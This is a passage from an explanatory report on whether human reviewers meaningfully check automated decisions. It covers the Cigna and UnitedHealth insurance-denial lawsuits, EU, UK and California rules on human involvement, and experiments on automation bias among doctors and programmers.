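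The average of 1.2 seconds per claim does not describe any one file, unlike the four seconds logged in *Bock*. A doctor who signs 50 denials together in a minute produces that average, but may not have looked at any of them. The former doctor who described clicking and submitting put the time at 10 seconds for 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each. That is a sixth of the average, so neither figure precisely measures how the doctors worked. The claim that doctors never opened the files is more damaging than either figure.

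Cigna told ProPublica that the outlet's reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that claims with the correct diagnosis codes were automatically approved. It called the description of doctors rejecting claims without examining them "incorrect" but declined to answer further questions. In court, Cigna said the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of PxDx, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

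The software may well have approved many claims, and the reporters could not establish what share it sent for denial. But quick approvals do not explain how doctors reviewed the denials. Because PxDx reviews take place after treatment, as Cigna also stressed, the harm to patients is usually an unexpected bill.

### Denials that depended on skipping the review

Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests on the PxDx list typically cost about as much, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay the claims.

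In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying every claim for this test without review. Officials estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost $200 per denial, Cigna would have lost money by issuing them. Batch signing therefore made it profitable to deny claims that Cigna would otherwise have paid.

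Some of those denials were probably right. Muney said the list targeted unneeded or even harmful care, and that requiring doctors to review each rejection would add administrative costs. Members and employers ultimately pay for unnecessary tests. But Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial, so it could not rely on appeals to reveal most of the mistakes.

### Kisting-Leung v. Cigna

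Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They relied partly on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, which requires the people running a plan to follow its terms. The patients alleged that their plans promised a decision on medical necessity "by a Medical Director". Cigna answered that its doctors did make the decisions, using PxDx.

Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected this defense in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He assumed that Cigna had discretion to interpret the plans, which would require the court to defer to any reasonable reading. Even so, he found that reading the plans to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with their plain language.

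Drozd also allowed a claim under a California statute that lets only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the relevant clinical issues, deny care as medically unnecessary. He thought doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each insurance claim could not even oversee the algorithm. ERISA overrides many state laws but makes an exception for laws that regulate insurance, and he held that the exception covered this statute.

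At this stage a judge must assume the patients' allegations are true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had worked this way. He also dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to revise them, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that covered their treatments. Patients could therefore challenge the missing review without first proving that Cigna owed them money, much as Bock could sue over a debt he owed.

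Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that the company had sent none for these patients' claims. The patients suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence. Like Raizy Felberbaum, they had to disprove a company's account of its own review.

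Cigna had mentioned PxDx in a 2016 letter to Randall Rentsch, so Drozd dismissed two of his three claims as filed too late. The third survived because it was not clear that Rentsch had actually known about the practice before he read the 2023 article.

By August 2026, only Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh remained as named plaintiffs. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to Morbey and Nicholson's *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In that filing, lawyers for both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to request class-action status. The trial was then scheduled for November 30, 2027. Cigna is also defending a similar case, *Snyder*, in Connecticut. Drozd's 2025 ruling appears to be the latest on whether signing a batch of denials counts as a doctor's decision.

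### What nH Predict estimates

The UnitedHealth case concerns patients in Medicare Advantage plans who were about to receive care or already receiving it. In these plans, private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health program mainly for older people. Someone leaving the hospital may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long to keep paying. If it stops, the patient has to pay or go without the care. The patients' out-of-pocket costs reached $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

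UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages this care with the help of nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with similar earlier patients. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the tool's estimates, including the patient's length of stay, amount of therapy, likely physical improvement and need for help afterward.

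About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patients and facilities. They use the estimates to plan discharge and to help set dates for checking whether a patient still qualifies for coverage. Coordinators may approve more care but may not deny it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors. UnitedHealth says the directors judge each patient individually under Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

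In principle, this arrangement is much better than PxDx because a doctor examines every case before a denial. But nH Predict can still affect which cases reach a doctor and when, because coordinators use it in scheduling their reviews. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) records the patients' central allegation that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors and made employees follow its "rigid criteria" under threat of dismissal. The Star Tribune reported that the patients, citing the news site Stat, also allege that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the model.

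If that is true, a coordinator would have a reason to refer a long stay to a doctor instead of approving it, and the doctor's independence and workload would matter a great deal. There are about 16 coordinators for each medical director. If each coordinator referred one case a day, a director working eight hours would have about half an hour per case. If each referred five, the director would have less than six minutes per case. It would also help to know how often directors approve stays that run well past the estimate. If they almost never did, UnitedHealth's claim that directors do not rely on the estimate would be harder to believe.

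### Why the 90% reversal rate is not an error rate

The patients accuse UnitedHealth of using a model that it knows "has a 90% error rate", a phrase quoted in Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The underlying allegation is narrower, that more than 90% of claim denials and more than 80% of denials of advance approval are reversed when patients appeal.

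PBS, citing federal data, reported that insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. That figure is not specific to nursing care, where appeals may be more common. At a 0.2% appeal rate, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals, and a 90% reversal rate would mean 18 of them succeeded. Those 18 might be the insurer's only mistakes, or there might be thousands more among the 9,980 denials that nobody appealed.

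Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate probably overstates how often denials are wrong. But very sick patients may be unable to appeal even a plainly wrong denial, which would lower the rate. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was a mistake, because the patient may have sent new records. The patients themselves allege that UnitedHealth pays claims late in the appeals process to avoid a final ruling, so some reversals could be tactical.

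Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, made a similar but more cautious argument about Cigna. According to ProPublica, she noted that about 80% of certain denials of advance approval were reversed, and asked whether PxDx denials might be similar. The question is fair, but PxDx deals with bills for care patients have already received, so its error rate could be very different.

A high reversal rate is still a good reason to look at the denials that nobody appealed. Independent doctors could examine a random sample of them and estimate how many were wrong.

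A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins cited this finding in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). A denial rate is useful because it includes people who didn't appeal. But UnitedHealth began using naviHealth and its software at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone. It's also unclear from the increase how many of the extra denials were wrong.

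### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The patients and their families sued in November 2023. Medicare members usually have to complete a four-level appeals process before going to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them from this requirement in February 2025. He relied on allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that got close to a final decision.

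Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare rules override state rules about coverage decisions. The two surviving claims are for breach of contract and breach of the related duty of good faith. UnitedHealth stated in its insurance documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about care. A court can determine whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether any particular patient needed more care.

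In March 2026 Elkins, of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents on the goals of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The order also covered documents on projected savings, staff pay and discipline, and the company's internal AI Review Board. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the tool's source code, data or medical guidelines. This division makes sense if the question is who made the decisions, because instructions and incentives are better evidence of that than code. But the patients will find it harder to test whether the tool's estimates were accurate.

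In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the patients argue, as one theory of damages, that members overpaid for their insurance because the premium included a review process they did not receive. This theory has an advantage over Bock's claim because it identifies a financial loss even for someone whose denial was medically correct. But it is hard to work out how much less a plan without the promised review would have been worth.

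UnitedHealth wants to defend itself with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from awarding damages that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. On September 1, 2026, Elkins allowed the company to add this defense and gave the patients until October 14 to identify their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). She did not decide whether the defense would succeed, and the court had not yet ruled whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

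### A written promise instead of an implied one

The insurance cases rest on firmer ground than the debt-collection cases in one respect, because the insurers put their promises in writing.

| | Collection lawyers | Cigna | UnitedHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the promise | A lawyer's signature or letterhead | Plan terms, plus a California statute | Insurance documents |
| Who is supposed to decide | A lawyer | A medical director | Clinical staff and physicians |
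| Main legal basis | FDCPA | ERISA and state law | Contract law |
| How a court reads the promise | As the least sophisticated consumer would | By its plain language, perhaps with deference to Cigna | By ordinary contract principles |

The patients do not need a survey to show what a signature or letterhead implies, but the exact wording matters more. UnitedHealth promised decisions by "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians". A nurse is arguably clinical staff, so the company might keep its promise with less involvement from doctors than Cigna's plans require.

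Neither phrase specifies which records the reviewer must read. Drozd could reject a mere push of a button without deciding how much more was necessary. An insurer might also drop the promise from next year's documents, much as a collection firm can add a disclaimer to a letter, but a statute is harder to avoid.

### What state laws require of the doctor

The passage of the California statute that Drozd applied in the Cigna case specifies who may deny care but not which records they must consult. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further by barring an insurer's software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent health professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

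The law covers AI, algorithms and "other software tools", so an insurer would gain little by arguing that a system like PxDx is not an algorithm. It also bars tools from basing their output solely on data about a group of patients. That rule would matter if an insurer using a system like nH Predict relied only on its comparison with earlier patients. Insurers must periodically review their tools' performance and let state regulators inspect the tools.

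Arizona's HB 2175, which took effect in July 2026, is probably the strongest recent law on the doctor's role. Before an insurer denies a claim or a request for advance approval as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment. The director may not rely solely on a recommendation from a program, a colleague or any other source. Signing 50 denials at once based on a software match would violate this rule. The state's insurance regulator is responsible for enforcing it.

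California's law is more specific than Arizona's about the records but less direct about independence. Neither sets a minimum review time or requires a log of what the doctor opened, so regulators could inspect the software and still not know whether the doctor had read the file. The CFPB's orders against Hanna and Forster & Garbus, with their login records, are stricter on this point.

State laws also leave many patients out. They generally do not bind employers that pay workers' medical claims themselves instead of buying insurance. Under Tunheim's reasoning, federal law would probably override these state laws for Medicare Advantage members, including the patients suing UnitedHealth.

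## How data-protection and AI laws define meaningful human involvement

State insurance laws like Arizona's cover one industry, while data-protection laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and California apply to automated decisions in many industries, including lending and hiring. The data-protection laws place extra duties on organizations that let a machine make important decisions about people. An organization could try to avoid those duties by having an employee click "refuse" after every low score and calling the result a human decision. Each law therefore needs a test of whether the employee's involvement is real.

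### Article 22 and the token gesture

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

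A human can therefore take part before the decision, which may keep it outside Article 22, or reconsider it afterward, as a safeguard when a machine made the decision alone. The later review helps only people who ask for it. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they had this right, according to survey research the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026.

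Article 22 does not define "solely", so the EU's national regulators gave guidance through their joint advisory body, the Article 29 Working Party. Its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) warn that an organization cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement". An employee who routinely applies a computer's profiles without influencing the results does not count. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture", and whoever carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the later review, the reviewer should also assess any new information supplied by the person affected, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* notes.

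"All the relevant data" is a demanding standard. In the case of Arthur Miller's store card, that data would presumably have included the card agreement and his letters disputing the debt. But the regulators didn't list any documents or explain what a reviewer should do when the organization doesn't hold the relevant data, which is the usual problem for debt buyers.

The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to be more practical. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), drew on court decisions, scientific literature and its own staff's experience. PPC Land reports that the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the algorithm and to use it when warranted. Under the final guidance of July 2025, reviewers should also consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection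 Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This addresses a recurring weakness in the debt cases, where reviewers compared a document only with the data used to produce it.

### What Uber could not show

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a company's evidence of human review in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had permanently closed some drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud, and the drivers wanted an explanation. The GDPR requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic involved in solely automated decisions, so the court had to establish whether the closures had been solely automated.

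Uber said its software only flagged suspicious behavior and that employees on a specialist Risk team then investigated. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court rejected it and found that the reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the employees had. WageIndicator's *April 2023* also notes that there were no examples or figures for drivers whom the Risk team had contacted after a temporary block and whose cases it had decided based on that conversation. However, WageIndicator also states that every case involved meaningful human intervention, which fits the lower court's ruling but contradicts Eurofound's account of the appeal.

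Uber failed mainly because it offered too little proof. Its Risk team may have examined some cases with care, but Uber described the team's role without showing what the team did in these drivers' cases. Mandarich won *Felberbaum* with similar evidence, largely because the consumer had to disprove it. In Amsterdam, Uber held the records and had to show that the review was real.

The court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions. American collection lawyers make a comparable argument about privilege, though a company's interest in hiding its fraud rules differs from a client's interest in confidential legal advice.

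According to WageIndicator, Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and the way the company allocated rides. In 2021 the lower court had found nothing in Ola's explanation to show that an employee intervened before the company deducted money from drivers' earnings, so it concluded that the deductions were automatic. The appeal court ordered Ola to explain how it used the score and the profile. The score and the profile raised a harder issue than the deductions, because a score affects a driver only when someone or something acts on it.

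### When a score is already a decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, took up that issue in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to banks. After a bank refused her a loan, an applicant known as OQ asked SCHUFA how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it made no decisions about her, because the bank decided whether to lend.

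The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, the German court that referred the case had reported that a poor score led to a refusal "in almost all cases". The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, OQ would have to ask the bank for an explanation, but the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to give her one.

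Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that a score is not obviously a decision, and that the court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The ruling therefore depends on a fact that could vary between lenders. It also does not define "strongly".

Suppose a bank's loan officers consider 1,000 applicants with poor scores and refuse 980 of them. They may be deferring to the score, or they may have read every file and found that the score was usually right. As with Ralph Gulko's approval rate in *Bock*, the percentage alone isn't enough to tell which. The bank could learn more by comparing applicants just below and just above its cutoff. If the cutoff is 500, people who score 499 and 501 should be almost equally good risks. If the officers refuse 98% of applicants just below the cutoff but only 10% just above it, they are almost certainly deferring to the score. If the refusal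 rate changes little at the cutoff, they are probably weighing something else.

The ruling makes it harder to avoid scrutiny of an automated system by pointing to a human who acts later in the process. It also puts responsibility on the organization that best understands the score. Under a similar rule, Niles and Angela Taylor could have demanded answers from whoever ran the system that supplied information to their lender's lawyers, if its output counted as a decision about them.

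### The fine against Uber and the plan to rewrite Article 22

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions it made about drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the Article 29 Working Party.

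The Dutch authority found what the CNIL, the French regulator that had received the drivers' complaint, calls a "complete absence of human intervention" (*Automated decisions*, 2026), so this fine is not a precedent on nominal review. Uber disputes the finding and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

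The size of the fine could change how companies weigh the cost of review. The CFPB's penalties against collection firms came to only a few dollars per lawsuit. EU regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and PPC Land puts Uber's fine at about 1.85% of turnover. But Uber may never pay the full amount. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines was under challenge or already annulled.

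Article 22 might change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to replace the individual right with a list of conditions under which organizations may decide automatically. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. A draft compromise among the member states appears to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a digital-rights group that welcomed the move. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position when EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber, reviewed the negotiations. The existing article remains in force in December 2026.

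### Overseers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight from the other direction. It does not exempt a decision because a person took part. Instead, Article 14 requires companies that build high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
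- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Under Article 26, the organization that uses the system must assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together the two articles cover the reviewer's abilities better than Article 22 does, and they explicitly address automation bias. But they mostly concern what an overseer is able to do. A company could train its staff well and give them a working override button, and the staff might still never use it.

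The Act also does not generally require a person to approve each result. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This rule is stricter than anything in the debt cases, but two people who both trust the machine could still confirm the same false match.

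Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed it through an amending law that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for standalone systems and August 2, 2028, for systems built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first. Until then, someone rejected by a hiring or lending system in the EU has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

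### The UK writes the phrase into law

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on February 5, 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires organizations to consider how far a decision depends on profiling, and it lets ministers declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement do or do not count.

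The new law also makes it easier for organizations to admit that a machine made a decision. Most solely automated decisions are now lawful if the organization tells people about them and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. An employer that doesn't want to review every applicant can therefore say so and provide the safeguards, much as the law firm in *Greco* could send letters without reviewing accounts if it told people it hadn't reviewed them. The employer still has some reason to claim human involvement, because the safeguards cost money and contested decisions take time.

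The Act sets a much lower bar for intelligence services. Their processing is "entirely automated" only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, so a chance to intervene is enough even if nobody takes it. Gulko's four-second check would have passed that test, since he could reject complaints and sometimes did.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explained how it reads the general definition in the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person should:

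- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence that outcome
- have discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account "the relevant data and factors on which the decision was based"

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Human involvement in designing the system is not enough either, because the designers finish their work before anyone knows whom it will affect. The ICO also tells organizations to record how the human took part.

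In *Weltman*, Judge Nugent gave lawyers credit for their work on the process as a whole. That reasoning would therefore not establish human involvement in the UK. But the ICO is only classifying decisions, and the UK rules generally still allow a process like Weltman's if the safeguards are in place.

The ICO's criterion on data is narrower than the Dutch guidance. The ICO counts it as meaningful involvement when a clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness and a manager reviews that data before issuing a warning. But if the clock ran ten minutes fast, or another manager had approved a later start, the data would look the same as for an employee who was late. A manager who had authority and read every entry could still warn an employee who had done nothing wrong. Asking the employee would be the easiest way to discover the mistake.

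A business might also avoid the legal rules by arguing that humans made the decision when they wrote the policy that its software applies. The ICO reasonably accepts this when a business decides which payment cards to take and software applies that policy. An insurer could describe a system like Cigna's PxDx, which matched procedures against a list that doctors had written, in similar terms. The insurer might lose that argument because the ICO says that evaluating personal information counts as a decision, but the line between applying a rule and evaluating a person is not always clear.

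### Red, amber and green applicants

The ICO has tested these ideas against hiring practices. Its *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers examined thought their software only supported human decisions. The software scored applicants, and hiring managers looked at the scores and selected people for the next stage. But the evidence suggested that managers often did not review low-scoring applicants at all.

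In the ICO's case study, software marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone, but studies the green applicants, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a human clicked the button and could have opened each applicant's answers.

This example shows how one process can contain both real and nominal review. If managers spend 23 minutes on each of 20 green applicants and 30 seconds on each of 80 red applicants, the employer could truthfully report an average of five minutes per applicant. But the people who most need someone to question the score get almost no attention. To see this, the employer would have to break down review times by the machine's recommendation.

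The guidance containing the five criteria is still a draft. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on May 29, and in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The final version will feed into a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). The Act's definition already binds organizations, but the ICO could still change its interpretation.

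### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency finished its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. The rules took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027, to comply. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, employment and health care.

The rules cover technology that replaces human decision-making or "substantially" replaces it, which means that the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

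- know how to interpret and use the output to make the decision
- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

If nobody meets these conditions, the business must tell people about the technology before using it, answer their requests for information about it and generally let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision.

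The second condition is stricter than the UK draft on records, because the reviewer must look at relevant information besides the output. Gulko's comparison of two screens would probably not meet it. It is less clear whether a reviewer must find relevant information that the business does not already have. If not, a business could make the review easier by collecting less.

The agency's earlier drafts also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, even if the human really made it. That would have been closer to SCHUFA, in which the court looked at how heavily banks relied on a score. Under the final rules, a loan officer who analyzes an applicant's file and then follows the score almost every time may still count as human involvement. A business deciding whether its process qualifies will therefore need evidence of the analysis itself, but the rules do not specify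 what that evidence should be.

### Five questions for each law

The table compares the texts on the points that mattered most in the debt cases. The entries for the GDPR and the UK include regulators' guidance, which courts do not have to follow.

| | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | UK Act and draft guidance | California rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What must the reviewer see? | All the relevant data | Enough to interpret the output; no case records named | The data and factors behind the decision | The output and other relevant information |
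| What must the reviewer know? | Enough to be competent to change the decision | The system's capacities and limits, and the risk of automation bias | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | How to interpret and use the output |
| Can the reviewer overrule the machine? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much time, or how many cases? | No figure | No figure | No figure, but the review must come before the decision takes effect | No figure |
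| What proof must remain? | A description of the human's role in the impact assessment | System logs, usually for at least six months | A record of how the human took part | No record of each review specified |

The four texts agree most on the reviewer's authority, but a reviewer can have formal authority and be afraid to use it. In the UnitedHealth case, patients allege that the company punished employees who departed from the software's estimates. None of the four texts expressly protects a reviewer who often disagrees with the machine. The Dutch requirement that reviewers use their authority when warranted comes closest. An employer's discipline records would be good evidence of whether staff can meet that requirement.

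The largest gap is the lack of a limit on reviewers' workload. A hiring manager who must review 500 applications in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, even without breaks. The Dutch authority has identified time pressure as a threat to meaningful intervention, and the ICO found that a high volume of applications encouraged managers to rely on scores, but neither has set a limit. A regulator could require each organization to estimate how long its reviews take and to employ enough reviewers to do them. A single minimum review time for every kind of decision would make little sense, because a late-attendance warning and a mortgage application take different amounts of work.

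The rules on proof are also weaker than they look. An impact assessment describes how a process should work, much as Mandarich's written procedure did, and system logs may record what the software did but not what the person read. The UK draft is better because it calls for a record of the human's part in the decision. But a note saying "reviewed by manager" might satisfy it, whereas the CFPB's orders required a login record for each account.

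None of the four texts expressly requires an organization to measure how often its reviewers catch a wrong result. A reviewer could have the right training, records and authority and still miss most of the machine's mistakes. Experiments can test whether this happens.

The EDPB has chosen automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*. This will give European regulators a chance to say what evidence of meaningful human involvement they expect. Employers whose managers reject low-scoring applicants with one click may then have to show what those managers looked at before deciding.

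## What experiments show about human reviewers catching machine errors

Judges have looked for signs of real review in how much time reviewers spent, what records they read and what judgment they used. Researchers can plant errors in a machine's work and test whether reviewers who show these signs catch more of them. Most of their subjects have been doctors, programmers or members of the public, so the results apply to lawyers only by analogy.

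### Doctors who trusted a wrong answer

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* Yet 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy. They were about equally bad at catching false statements and missing information, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

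Training in the weaknesses of AI doesn't solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six suggestions. Those doctors averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for the others. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the wrong suggestions was probably larger. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, it matters little that the version of ChatGPT is now old.

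Earlier experiments had found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

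People may also defer most on hard cases, where they most need to think for themselves. In *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, pathologists classified 76% of the hardest cases correctly when working alone, but only 31% when the software gave them a wrong answer.

### Whether more time helps

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a result, even though the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

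Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This supports the courts' suspicion of very short reviews, though some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code after finding the defect. Participants who missed a defect might still have missed it if they had spent longer.

Participants' confidence was almost useless for telling whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A lawyer who swears that he reviewed a file properly may therefore be sincere and still have missed the mistake. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a somewhat better guide, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it.

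Participants also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they caught a defect, perhaps because they had stopped to read and think. An employer that counts clicks and keystrokes as evidence of careful review could reward reviewers who catch fewer defects.

Medical laboratories provide better evidence on workload, because their staff do the same task all day. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes of experts and novices* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2018) cites research on technicians who look for abnormal cells on slides with the help of automated imaging. When the time per slide fell by about a quarter, from 5 minutes to 3.7, the technicians reported abnormalities on 8.3% of slides instead of 10.4%. Their rate of missed abnormalities (false negatives) nearly doubled, from 3.8% to 7.0%.

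The US Food and Drug Administration had limited technicians to 100 slides a day, then allowed 200 for those using one such imaging system. In an eight-hour day with no breaks, a technician would have 4.8 minutes per slide at the lower limit and 2.4 at the higher one, which is well below the 3.7 minutes at which misses had already increased. Technicians don't have to work at the limit, but the higher limit is justified only if the machine saves more time than this evidence supports.

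Time pressure affects experts too. Trueblood and colleagues asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to identify cancerous blood cells in images, allowing five seconds per image in some rounds and one second in others. The pathologists were generally better, but both groups became less cautious when they had to rush.

### Original records and explanations

The courts in *Miller* and *Bock* wanted lawyers to look past the client's summary. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar difference, between explanations and links to sources, by having 308 people answer difficult factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Links to sources led them to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

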